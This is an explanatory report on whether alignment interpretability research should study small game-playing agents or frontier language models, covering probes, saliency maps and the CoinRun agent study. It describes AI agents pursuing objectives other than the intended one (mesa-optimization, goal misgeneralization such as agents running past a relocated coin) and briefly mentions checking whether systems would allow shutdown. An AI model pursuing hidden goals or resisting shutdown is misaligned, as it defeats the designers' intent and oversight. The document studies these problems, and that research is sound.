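# Interpreting small game-playing agents or frontier language models: a dispute over research strategy in AI alignment

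## What is the dispute about?

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. One branch, interpretability research, looks inside trained neural networks, because behavioural tests may not reveal what a system would do in untested situations. Researchers disagree about which networks to study. Some study small agents, which are networks that learn to act in a game or simulated environment and usually have about a million to a few hundred million adjustable numbers (weights). Others think researchers should study frontier language models, the most capable general-purpose language models at a given time, because those are the systems companies deploy.

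Both camps want to know whether a trained network contains anything like a goal or a plan, and how to tell. The answers depend on how these networks learn and what researchers can establish with the available tools.

### How an agent learns to act

Reinforcement learning trains a network by trial and error. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, describe a toy case. An agent in a maze receives a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and all the doors in its training mazes happen to be red. At every step the network takes in an observation, say an image of the maze, and puts out a probability for each available move. That mapping from observations to probabilities is the policy. Many agents have a second output, the value function, which estimates how much reward is still to come, with distant rewards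 counting for less:

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\right]$$

Here $s$ is the current situation, $r_t$ is the reward $t$ steps later, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor slightly below 1. In the maze, $V$ amounts to the chance of reaching a door, discounted for the time it will take.

An untrained agent moves more or less at random. When a move turns out better than the value function estimated, the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make that move more likely next time, and when it turns out worse, less likely. The algorithm also adjusts the value function's estimates towards the rewards that followed. Researchers call the policy the actor and the value function the critic. No one writes a goal into the network during this process. Reward changes the weights during training, and once training stops, the agent's moves depend only on its observations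 and its final weights.

### Reading a network from the inside

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a network's behaviour by the computations inside it. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a person understands a network when knowing its mechanisms lets them predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve some other practical aim with it. Researchers work from the network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output.

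Attribution divides an output among the inputs or activations that produced it. If the maze agent turns a corner and its value function jumps from 0.6 to 0.9, an attribution method splits that rise of 0.3 across the image, and might assign most of it to the patch that shows a red door. That patch contains both the door's color and its shape, so the attribution can't be used to tell which of them caused the rise. Many attribution methods rely on gradients, which measure how much the output would change if each input changed slightly. Sharkey and colleagues note that this is a first-order approximation and sometimes a poor one, and they cite tests in which some gradient methods gave attributions that did not depend on the model.

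A linear probe is a linear model trained to predict one chosen piece of information from the activations. A researcher could record the maze agent's activations at thousands of positions, label each position "door to the left" or "door to the right", and fit a weighted sum of the activations that predicts the label. If the sum predicts well in new mazes, the activations contain information about the door's direction.

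However, a successful probe shows only that a network contains information, not whether the network uses it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only examples in which every main verb was in the past tense. Tense never varied, so it could not help with the task. A probe still recovered tense from the networks' representations of other sentences with roughly 80% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. Accuracy was hardly better for networks trained on the ordinary mix of tenses. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors. When the networks started with random word vectors instead, tense probes reached only 60 to 63%.

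To test whether a network uses a piece of information, researchers use causal interventions, changing activations or weights and checking whether behaviour changes as a hypothesis predicts. In an example from Sharkey and colleagues, a language model reads "the capital of France is", and the experimenter overwrites some of its activations with those from "the capital of Italy is". If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, the overwritten activations carried the information that differed between the prompts. The experiment shows nothing about what the prompts have in common, such as the fact that the answer should be a city. Interventions can also put a network into internal states that never occur in normal operation, where it may behave oddly for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis. Sharkey and colleagues still recommend using probes only to generate hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses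 with interventions. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), a probe predicted the agent's directions fairly well (an F1 accuracy score of 72 out of 100), but edits based on it changed the agent's action as intended only 7% of the time.

### What would count as a goal inside a network?

In a new environment with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the maze agent might head for the doors or for the red objects. Both habits earned full reward in training.

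Hubinger and colleagues gave a precise account of one way this could go wrong. They call a system an optimizer if it internally searches through a space of possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. The training algorithm is an optimizer in this sense, because it searches through possible weights. If the network that it produces also performs such a search, that network is a mesa-optimizer, and the objective that guides its search is its mesa-objective. The inner alignment problem is the problem of closing any gap between the reward that training used and the mesa-objective. (Outer alignment concerns a different gap, between the reward and what the designers wanted.)

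The definition of a mesa-optimizer strictly requires internal search. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer, because the person who designed it did the searching. An agent that reaches red objects through a bundle of reflexes is not a mesa-optimizer, however reliably it reaches them. Representing a plan is not enough either. Taufeeque and colleagues define a plan as a sequence of future actions, and search as generating several candidate plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the best, so a network could represent a plan without having compared it with another.

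Why expect training to produce search at all? Hubinger and colleagues offer a small model. Let training have a total budget $P$ of optimization effort, spread over $N$ situations that each need their own policy. Let $x$ be the optimization that the network does for itself in each situation, and $f(x)$ the training effort needed to find a network capable of it. Each situation then receives

$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x.$$

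Training has to divide its remaining effort among all $N$ situations, while the network can apply its own search entirely to the one it faces. If $f$ is smooth and rises ever more steeply, the best $x$ lies where $f'(x) = N$, so more varied environments favour more internal search. The paper calls this a toy model with questionable assumptions. By the same reasoning, a network needs no search for tic-tac-toe, because simple rules are enough for perfect play, but a plain network that played chess well would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search. Difficult board and puzzle games are therefore a natural place to look for internal search. But the paper predicted mesa-optimization mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019, and warned that it would be hard to recognize without a general, precise definition of "optimizer". A footnote adds that search may be neither necessary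 nor sufficient for the coherent, unsafe objectives that are the real concern.

Goal misgeneralization is a looser idea, and researchers can observe it in an agent's behaviour. It occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the one it was trained for. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) contrasts this with a loss of skill, using an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent navigated the obstacles as skilfully as before but followed the partner and incurred repeated penalties. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that a better model of the environment should help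 an incompetent agent but could make a misdirected one worse.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) formalize the idea in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, whose examples include a CoinRun agent that ignored a relocated coin. An agent meets their criterion if it gets low reward in the new environment and, on average, $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$, meaning that its path $\tau$ is more probable if a goal-seeker produced it than if a mechanical rule did. They concede that this calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments. They also state that goal misgeneralization can occur without mesa-optimization and that their experiments do not demonstrate mesa-optimization. The definition in Shah and colleagues likewise requires no internal representation of a goal, and it does not require reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues prompted Gopher,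 a language model with 280 billion weights, with ten worked arithmetic examples in which it had to ask for two unknown values. Given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" before answering.

### Why study agents?

In 2020, researchers who had studied the internals of an agent trained on the platform game CoinRun gave two reasons for such work. The first, which this report calls the influence argument, is that reinforcement learning applies to a very wide range of tasks and seems likely to play a part in increasingly influential AI systems, so people need to be able to scrutinize what it produces. The second, the testbed argument, is that agents pose distinctive challenges for interpretability techniques, which makes them useful for developing and checking those techniques.

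These arguments depend on different evidence. The influence argument depends on how powerful systems get built. *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems in mechanistic interpretability, judged it fairly likely that artificial general intelligence would involve a significant component of reinforcement learning, and developers now usually use reinforcement learning to train frontier language models to act with tools. This supports the argument's emphasis on reinforcement learning, but if the influential system is a language model that researchers can study directly, its importance is no reason to study a maze agent instead. The argument for the maze agent also assumes that reinforcement learning produces similar mechanisms in both, and only a comparison of their internals could support that assumption.

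The testbed argument depends on whether methods developed on game agents later work on other networks, and whether developing them on agents took fewer resources than starting on a language model. The agents themselves don't need to matter outside the laboratory. The argument could still hold even if goals in small agents turned out to look nothing like goals in language models, but it would fail if the methods worked only because the game had a tidy grid and six kinds of object.

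The strongest case for small agents is that a researcher knows a game's reward exactly, can change the environment (by moving a door, for example) and rerun the episode, and can test a claim about a goal by editing the activations that supposedly hold it. *200 COP in MI* asks whether models learn internal representations of goals and whether they form plans, and advises starting with the smallest model that works. Biologists have long learned from fruit flies in this way. The post cautions that its writer's expertise was in language models, that agents will probably be harder to reverse-engineer than other networks, and that some simple tasks may be too simple to be interesting.

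Critics reply that researchers' time is scarce and the systems of concern are already available for study. Sharkey and colleagues, who also set out the benefits of such model organisms, warn that studying them alone risks merely producing true statements about network structure, and that small toy models may encourage methods that fail in settings relevant to safety. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) also questions whether findings from toy models carry over to large networks. Both are judgements by reviewers of the field, not measurements of failed transfer. Transfer is also uncertain for language-model research. *Unboxing the Black Box* found that the vast majority of mechanistic work had covered just three families of image and text models, and called it an open question how far the results generalize.

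### Systems, methods and completeness

Part of the dispute comes from conflating separate questions, including which systems to study and which methods to use. The question of method arises whichever system researchers study. In a maze agent or a language model, a probe can find only the concepts that someone thought to look for, while reverse engineering starts from the network's parts and tries to work out what each does.

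The dispute also concerns how complete an explanation to demand. Sharkey and colleagues observe that this depends on the purpose. Watching for one kind of bad behaviour may require understanding a network over a narrow range of tasks, whereas formal verification might require understanding it over the whole range. A researcher could study games without seeking complete explanations, or could insist on a complete explanation of a frontier model. In practice, the choice of what to study and the choice of how fully to explain it tend to be linked. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, for example, announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* a move from ambitious reverse engineering to problems with measurable proxy tasks, and Nanda, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, tied this move to safety challenges on today's models. The CoinRun group made a different combination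 of choices in 2020. They studied a small agent, relied heavily on attribution, and wanted techniques aimed at explaining every essential feature of a network, while allowing that this might prove impossible at scale.

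## What did researchers learn from Atari and CoinRun agents?

Much of the early work on the internals of game-playing agents used Atari 2600 games, then the usual benchmark for deep reinforcement learning. An Atari agent receives the pixels on the screen, chooses joystick moves, and gets rewards based on the game's score. By the mid-2010s such agents could beat human players at games like Pong and Breakout, but their scores didn't show how they chose their moves.

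### Maps of Atari agents

Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, studied deep Q-networks, which have no separate policy. A Q-network estimates the future reward $Q(s,a)$ that would follow each action $a$ in situation $s$, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Training pushes $Q(s,a)$ towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s',b),$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the situation that follows and $b$ stands for any move available there. A move is therefore worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best move after it. An agent like this is called model-free, because no one gives it or explicitly teaches it a model of how the game changes from one moment to the next.

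Zahavy and his co-authors recorded the 512 activations of the network's last hidden layer in 120,000 game states. They used t-SNE to plot the states on a two-dimensional map, where states with similar activations tend to lie close together. They colored the map by hand-chosen properties of the game, such as the ball's position, and looked for clusters.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. A good strategy is to dig a tunnel through one side of the wall so that the ball can bounce around above it. Three clusters on the map contained states where the agent was digging a tunnel on the left, and once play entered these clusters, it stayed there until the tunnel was finished. Another cluster came from an emulator bug that sometimes let the ball through an unfinished tunnel. The network gave those states high values, as it did states with a finished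 tunnel. Zahavy and colleagues took this as a sign that the network represented the game's dynamics as well as its pixels, and they claimed more broadly that Q-networks learn an internal model of the game without being explicitly trained to.

The clusters don't provide enough evidence for that claim. In *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games*, Zhang, Lieffers and Pvarelal (2024) pointed out that Atari scenes are fixed, so states with the same meaning also tend to look alike, and a network might group them because their pixels match. They also found that t-SNE produced a very different map when they halved the number of states from a CoinRun agent or changed the random seed. They then looked for clusters in games with randomly generated levels, and 15 evaluators mostly agreed with statements that the clusters were interpretable. But the researchers had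 built a clustering module into the agent's training, and t-SNE showed no clear clusters in an ordinary agent, so it is hard to tell how much of the structure would have appeared without the module.

Zahavy and colleagues showed that their clusters helped predict how a game would go. They summarized play as a set of transitions between automatically chosen clusters, and flagged a game when its transitions began to look like those of low-scoring games. Leaving out the flagged games raised the average score by 36% in Breakout, 20% in Seaquest and 4.7% in Pacman. The whole increase came from discarding games that were likely to end badly, not from better play by the agent.

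Saliency maps are a more direct way to connect the screen to the agent's choices. They highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made theirs by blurring a small region of the latest frame and measuring how much the agent's output changed:

$$S_\pi(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left\|\pi_u(I_{1:t}) - \pi_u(I'_{1:t})\right\|^2.$$

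Here $I_{1:t}$ is the sequence of frames up to time $t$, $I'_{1:t}$ is that sequence with the last frame blurred around pixel $(i,j)$, and $\pi_u$ is the network's scores for the possible actions before it turns them into probabilities. A second map does the same for the value function.

Their Pong agent beat the game's built-in opponent over 95% of the time, often with a shot that the opponent could not return. From watching it play, the researchers thought it was luring the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aiming at the top. But the saliency maps suggested that while the agent lined up the shot, its choice of move depended almost entirely on the position of its own paddle and hardly at all on the ball. They concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that worked because the ball and the opponent were fully predictable. That may be right, but the network also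 had a memory, and the maps were made by blurring only the latest frame. An agent that remembered the ball's course from earlier frames could have produced a similar map.

Greydanus and colleagues also tested their saliency maps on a case where they knew the answer. They added "hint pixels" to the top of the screen that encoded the move an expert agent would make, then trained networks to copy the expert, which the networks could do using the hints alone. Control networks got random hint pixels, so they had to use the game itself. All the networks scored at or above human level, and the researchers couldn't tell the two groups apart by watching them play, but the saliency maps clearly showed the difference. Before seeing the maps, 35.5% of 31 surveyed students picked the control agent as the one with the more robust strategy, and afterwards 58.1% did. So saliency can reveal that an agent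 relies on the wrong part of the screen, at least when that part is a few pixels separate from the rest of the game.

Earlier work on interpreting Atari agents had mostly examined one training algorithm on a few games. In *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2018) released agents trained by seven algorithms on 55 games, with at least three training runs each, and tools for inspecting them. The networks shared nearly the same architecture, so researchers could compare the effects of the algorithms. In Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine, the researchers found a neuron that responded to submarines in an agent trained with Ape-X, a variant of Q-learning. They found no such neuron in agents trained by evolutionary algorithms, whose activations looked more spread out. Images synthesized to excite particular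 neurons showed recognizable game objects for some networks, but not for the outputs of the standard Q-network. The comparisons were preliminary, but they suggest that a finding about one agent may not hold for another that has nearly the same architecture and plays the same game but was trained by a different algorithm.

### Do saliency maps support the stories told about them?

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019), Atrey, Clary and Jensen reviewed how researchers had used saliency maps. In a pool of 90 papers, they found 11 that used the maps to explain agents, and these made 46 claims. In all 46, the researchers treated the highlighted regions as what the agent was focusing on. In 40 they also explained the agent's behaviour, and they gave further experimental evidence for only three. In one claim, Zahavy and colleagues wrote of a Seaquest map that the network noticed a diver but "misunderstood"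 it as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues called this unfalsifiable, because it is unclear what observation could show that a network had not misunderstood something.

They proposed stating each claim in a form that an experiment could refute, such as "a set of objects is salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour." They also intervened on the game's objects instead of its pixels, because blurring or masking pixels produces an image that the game would never show, and the network's response to it may mean little. They used Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games with adjustable objects, to move the objects and have the game draw an ordinary frame. They trained actor-critic agents on Breakout and on Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, and tested three popular kinds of explanation.

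Saliency maps of a Breakout agent highlighted the tunnel through the bricks, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the maps should highlight the tunnel wherever it is. Atrey and colleagues tested this by shifting the bricks sideways. Saliency on the tunnel weakened when the bricks moved left and strengthened when they moved right, and moving the ball and paddle left as well did not restore the pattern. This is evidence against the agent having a general concept of a tunnel, but an agent that had learned to dig in one particular place would also fail the test. The agent in *Graying the black box*, which dug its tunnel on the left, may have learned to do this.

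In Amidar, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own character, which suggested that the agent used the score to choose its route. In separate tests, the researchers reset the displayed score at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, fixed it for the whole game, and made it count down. The agent's reward fell by varying amounts, usually because it died early, while the saliency of the score over the course of the game changed little. Correlations between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.04 to 0.27, and only one was statistically significant. The agent's behaviour did depend on the displayed score, but the saliency maps could not show how.

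The last hypothesis was that the agent watched for nearby enemies, because enemies seemed to light up in the saliency maps as they approached. Over 1,000 frames, an enemy's distance and its saliency were at most weakly correlated, and the sign of the correlation varied from enemy to enemy. That simple check would have been enough to rule out the pattern people had seen in the maps. When the researchers moved enemies closer or further away, the effect was close to zero.

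Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are useful for exploring an agent and suggesting hypotheses, but cannot establish causal explanations on their own. Their evidence came from two games and one kind of agent, so it doesn't show that saliency maps always mislead, and the maps did work in the hint-pixel experiment. The claim there, that an output depends on certain pixels, is close to what a saliency map measures, whereas "the agent aims at tunnels" is a claim about a concept and a purpose. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) reported a similar problem with saliency methods applied to networks that had learned a reward function: the methods often picked out irrelevant changes in the network's output.

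### Taking apart a CoinRun agent

The CoinRun group also used attribution, but applied it to a layer inside the network, then tested the results by editing the weights. CoinRun is a platform game in which the agent runs and jumps past buzzsaws, enemies and lava to reach a coin at the end of the level. The game generates a new layout for each level, so memorizing routes doesn't help. The only reward is a fixed bonus for the coin, so the agent's value function estimates its chance of completing the level, discounted for time.

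The network received one 64 by 64 pixel image at a time and had no memory, so the game painted the agent's speed into a corner of each image. Five convolutional layers, which look for the same patterns at every position in the image, fed into fully connected layers that produced the value estimate and the probabilities of nine actions. The researchers had started with twelve convolutional layers and cut them to five to make the network easier to interpret. This change concentrated the object detectors in the third layer. After about 2 billion steps of training, the agent failed roughly one level in 200.

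To find out which activations in the third layer raised or lowered the value estimate, the group used a method called integrated gradients. Write the value function as $V(x) = F(A(x))$, where $A(x)$ is the layer's activations for image $x$ and $F$ is the rest of the network. A simple attribution would multiply each activation by the gradient of $F$ at that point. This goes wrong when an output levels off. Suppose $F(a)$ equals $a$ up to 1 and stays at 1 after that, and the activation is 2. The gradient at 2 is zero, so the simple method gives the activation no credit, although it raised the output from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the straight path from zero to the actual activations:

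$$\left(\int_0^1 \nabla_a F\big(\alpha A(x)\big)\,d\alpha\right) \odot A(x),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. In the example, the average gradient is one half, and multiplying by 2 gives the correct total of 1. In general the entries add up to $V(x) - F(0)$, so the method splits the whole value estimate, above a fixed baseline, among positions in the image and channels in the layer. (A channel is one of the 32 pattern detectors that the layer applies at every position.)

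Thirty-two channels are a lot to follow in a video, so the group compressed them. They computed attributions for a few thousand images and put them in a table $M$, with one row for each position in each image and one column for each channel. Because attributions can be negative, they moved the negative parts into extra rows and reversed their signs. They then applied non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates the table as a product $M \approx WH$ of two matrices with no negative entries. Each row of $H$ is a direction, a weighted mix of channels that tend to matter together, and $W$ records how strongly each direction appears at each position. Most of the directions were close to single channels.

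The group named the directions by looking at the image patches that activated them most. Some names were clear, such as "coin" and "enemy moving left", but others were guesses, such as "buzzsaw obstacle or platform". The coin feature also responded to one of the speed markers in the corner. In the finished display, colored circles over the game showed which objects were raising or lowering the value estimate at each moment.

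The researchers could usually work out from this display why the agent had failed. In one hand-picked case, an enemy passed in front of a buzzsaw while the agent was in mid-air. The agent, which had no memory, drifted too far to the right and could not avoid the buzzsaw when it came back into view.

The researchers also looked for moments when events went much better or worse than the value function had predicted, and found two errors they called hallucinations. In the first, the value estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because the coin feature responded to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background beside a wall. In the second, it dropped from 94% to 85%, mainly because the buzzsaw feature responded to the agent crouching against a mottled background. Neither error lasted long enough to affect what the agent did.

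In CoinRun, the buzzsaw feature sometimes had a positive attribution right next to a negative one. The researchers' best guess was that some objects nearly always appear together, so the network can divide the credit between them in odd ways. If a coin and a long wall both mark the end of a level, and seeing both should raise the value by 2%, the network might add 1% for each, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. The total is the same either way, so the negative attribution doesn't mean that walls are bad for the agent.

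The group then tested two of its features by removing them. If $v$ is the direction for a feature, the matrix

$$P = I - \frac{vv^\top}{\|v\|^2}$$

deletes whatever part of the activations lies along $v$ and leaves the rest alone. Multiplying the next layer's weights by $P$ makes that layer blind to the feature. The group ran each version of the agent on 10,000 levels and counted the failures by cause.

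| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other or multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, with buzzsaws made invisible | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Removing the buzzsaw feature increased buzzsaw failures more than thirtyfold and barely changed other failures. Removing the feature for left-moving enemies mainly increased failures involving those enemies. Failures involving right-moving enemies rose less, which makes sense because enemies can turn around. Causal interventions like these are much better evidence than a saliency map alone. However, the group removed only two features, and the edits tested how the agent detects hazards, not what it was pursuing. In a later experiment, CoinRun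 agents ignored a coin that researchers had moved.

The last row of the table gives the result its scale. If the buzzsaw feature had been the agent's only way of detecting buzzsaws, removing it should have been about as bad as making the buzzsaws invisible. Instead the edited agent failed 12.76% of levels because of buzzsaws, against 32.20%. The edit produced about 39% of the increase in failures that true blindness did. When the group repeated the procedure they got this to around 50%, and could go no further without damaging the agent's other abilities. They concluded that the network had other ways of detecting buzzsaws, which their display had not picked out. (The 39% is a share of failures, so it can't be read as the share of the network's information about buzzsaws that the feature held.)

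That gap matters to anyone who hopes to use interpretability as a safety check. A researcher who had seen only the first two rows might reasonably have thought that the buzzsaw detector had been found and switched off, when the agent could still avoid many buzzsaws by other means. The group learned this because it could make every buzzsaw in the game invisible to the agent and see how it performed. Small testbeds allow this kind of check, and the result shows how incomplete an explanation can be even when it looks successful and the network has five convolutional layers.

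### Does variety in training make networks easier to interpret?

The group found clear features only in the third convolutional layer, which detected objects. The early layers seemed to have memorized particular patterns of color, and the later ones to respond to hard-to-interpret mixtures of objects. CoinRun randomizes where its objects go, but it draws them with a small set of images and moves them by a few simple rules. This led the group to propose the diversity hypothesis. It says that a network will usually develop features people can understand, whether of colors, objects or something more abstract, if its training data vary enough at that same level of abstraction, and only if they do.

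They reasoned that a network trained on only a few levels can do well by memorizing them, using features that a person may not recognize. With many levels, the network has to generalize, so it must learn something that holds across all of them, such as what a buzzsaw looks like. They didn't mean the "if" half strictly, since learning a varied feature helps the network only if the feature is relevant to the task.

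There was already good evidence that agents memorize when they can. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports training agents on a fixed sequence of levels, roughly as Atari agents are trained. In most games the agents became competent at the first several levels, but testing them on levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing general. If the diversity hypothesis is right, the Atari games may have been a poor place to look for clear features.

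To test the hypothesis, the CoinRun group used seven training sets, ranging from 100 to 100,000 levels, and trained two agents on each. Two researchers then judged what share of eight features in each agent was interpretable, based on whether a feature consistently focused on the same objects and whether its effect on the value estimate made sense. For each training set size, the table gives the two agents' average for unseen levels completed. It also gives the average and range of the share of interpretable features across the four combinations of agent and judge.

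| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features judged interpretable | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% | 4–53% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% | 6–23% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% | 10–21% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% | 24–45% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% | 54–90% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% | 75–90% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% | 70–96% |

All of the agents completed over 99% of the levels they had trained on, so their performance differed only on new levels. Agents trained on few levels had mostly obscure features, while those trained on many had mostly clear ones. When an agent trained on 100 levels, its value estimate rose so smoothly that it seemed to have memorized how long each level took. Its features focused on irrelevant background objects.

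The trend is strong, but the measurements are rough. For one of the agents with 100 training levels, one judge called 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other called 8.75% interpretable. Between 100 and 1,000 levels, the agents got better at unseen levels but their features got no clearer. The group acknowledged that the judges, who didn't see the number of training levels, could partly guess it from how smooth the value estimate was. It also acknowledged that they stopped judging once they thought the trend was clear, which introduces selection bias. The group said that the results should be considered mainly illustrative and that the hypothesis was still "highly unproven".

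The scoring also had a problem. The judges marked a feature down if background objects affected the value estimate, because they thought the background should not matter. But an agent that has memorized its levels may be using the background to tell where it is. An attribution that showed this would correctly explain a badly trained agent, yet the judges would have counted it against interpretability. So the experiment partly measured whether agents relied on what people expected, which is closer to generalization than to interpretability.

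In the same study, the group also tried to synthesize images that would excite particular neurons. This method works well on networks trained on photographs, but here it produced only clouds of color beyond the first layer. Lack of visual variety in CoinRun might explain this, although the results did not improve when the group retrained the agent on randomly generated object images or, separately, added noise to the pixels. The group suggested that an agent could still rely on small visual shortcuts, and that variety may only help if the task forces the network to deal with it.

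Searches of the later literature found no direct test of the hypothesis, though one may exist. The closest studies don't vary the main variable, the variety of the training data. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applied attribution methods to five kinds of CoinRun agent, but trained them all on ten levels, so it compares training methods and can't show the effect of adding levels. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) studied 61 language models trained to show particular quirks. Even when the quirk, the training method and the strength of the behaviour were held fixed, changing how the training data were generated substantially changed how well interpretability techniques worked. This fits the general idea that training data affect how easy a network is to interpret, but doesn't show that variety helps. The researchers also mixed unrelated data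 into some of the training because they hypothesized that breadth would make a quirk harder to find. Variety could have both effects, since a network might have clearer features overall while one unusual behaviour becomes harder to find.

### What the CoinRun group wanted from later research

The group thought large neural networks were the most likely basis for highly capable AI, and that researchers had a reasonable chance of thoroughly understanding even very large ones. It hoped interpretability research would have four qualities. The first was scalability, meaning that the lessons, if not the techniques themselves, should have some chance of applying to harder problems and larger networks. The second was trustworthiness, meaning that explanations should be faithful to the network, so that even incomplete ones would not be fatally biased, as they might be if researchers selected explanations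 because people liked them. The third was exhaustiveness, which meant aiming to explain every essential feature of a network. Finally, the group wanted techniques that needed not much more computation than training did and, ideally, did not require anyone to train networks differently.

The CoinRun study meets these standards unevenly. Its edits are good evidence of trustworthiness for two features, but the agent kept some ability to avoid buzzsaws afterward, which shows that the analysis was not exhaustive. The group linked the diversity hypothesis to exhaustiveness because, if networks keep some obscure, memorized features even after varied training, techniques that find only the clear ones will miss part of what a more capable system does. The group had already reshaped the network to make it easier to study. It reported no noticeable loss of performance, but CoinRun is an easy game, and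 developers of a frontier model would have more to lose. The study did not test scalability, and much of the work consisted of people naming features by eye.

How much those limits matter depends on the use. Dorner and Gavenčiak (2020) separated research questions from tasks that people must carry out reliably and quickly. Researchers might answer once, with great effort, whether a certain training process tends to produce mesa-optimizers, and small agents could help with that. But people would have to check every new AI system to see whether it will let them switch it off, and a method that needs weeks of expert attention would be little use for that.

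According to the same post, most alignment proposals were about creating or understanding agents, and reinforcement learning was the current way to build them, yet little research tried to interpret agents trained this way. A reader replied that part of DeepMind's safety team was working on this, but acknowledged that the group was small compared with the reinforcement learning community.

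## Did interpretability reveal the CoinRun agent's real goal?

The 2020 analysis found a feature that responded to coins, and the value function usually gave it positive weight, so seeing a coin tended to raise the agent's estimate of its chances of success. This suggested that the agent had learned to go after coins, but in every training level the coin was at the far right end, where there was also a long wall. An agent that ran right and dodged the hazards would have earned the same reward as one that looked for the coin.

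### Moving the coin

Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separated the two possibilities by moving the coin. They later retitled the paper *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and the formal definition given earlier comes from that version. They used games from Procgen, a benchmark of video games with randomly generated levels. Their agents were actor-critics without memory, in which a convolutional network processed the screen and two smaller networks on top of it produced the policy and the value function. Each agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, which took about 30 hours on a single graphics processor. The researchers then tested the CoinRun agent on levels where the coin was in a random place the agent could reach.

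The agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin. Sometimes it ran into the coin by accident, and often it missed the coin and went on to the end of the level. The CoinRun group had analysed a different network, so the team also tried the group's published network on the changed levels. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, a post about the project by jbkjr (Jack Koch) and Langosco (2021), reports that this network did the same thing.

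How often an agent gets a moved coin means little without a baseline. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a similar agent and ran it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. A program that only switched at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving down and right got it in 55.50%. The researchers thought the small difference plausibly came from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. In one level, the trained agent ended up jumping against the right-hand wall forever, with the coin in view behind it. These percentages aren't comparable with the counts in the original paper, which used a different baseline.

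Shah and colleagues also repeated the experiment with ten training runs, a different training algorithm and a network with memory. When they made the coin invisible, the reward on the changed levels stayed nearly the same. So when the agents did collect coins, they were not steering towards them.

Koch and colleagues then placed the coin at random in 0, 2, 3, 6 or 11% of training levels. On the changed levels, they counted how often agents reached the end without the coin, and how often they died or got stuck before reaching either. Agents reached the end without the coin less often as the share of random coins rose. A commenter on the post, adamShimi, pointed out that 2% was enough to cut these failures to about a third, but that agents also died or got stuck more often. He guessed that those agents had learned that the task involved more than going right but weren't yet competent at the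 rest of it. In Shah and colleagues' version, spreading the coins over the last 20% of each training level was enough for agents to collect them anywhere.

The fix is easy for someone who knows what to vary. CoinRun's layouts already varied widely, and the 2020 group had linked that variety to clear, recognizable features, but the variety did not distinguish the coin from the end of the level. The published network had a recognizable coin feature and still ran past the coin.

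### Mazes, keys and chests

Koch and colleagues suspected that the agent had learned to go right because this is a simple rule for choosing actions. They found similar behaviour in a maze game where the reward, a piece of cheese, was always in the top right corner during training. When they moved the cheese, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. adamShimi objected that getting to the corner of a maze seems much more complicated than always moving right, so simplicity may explain less in the maze than in CoinRun.

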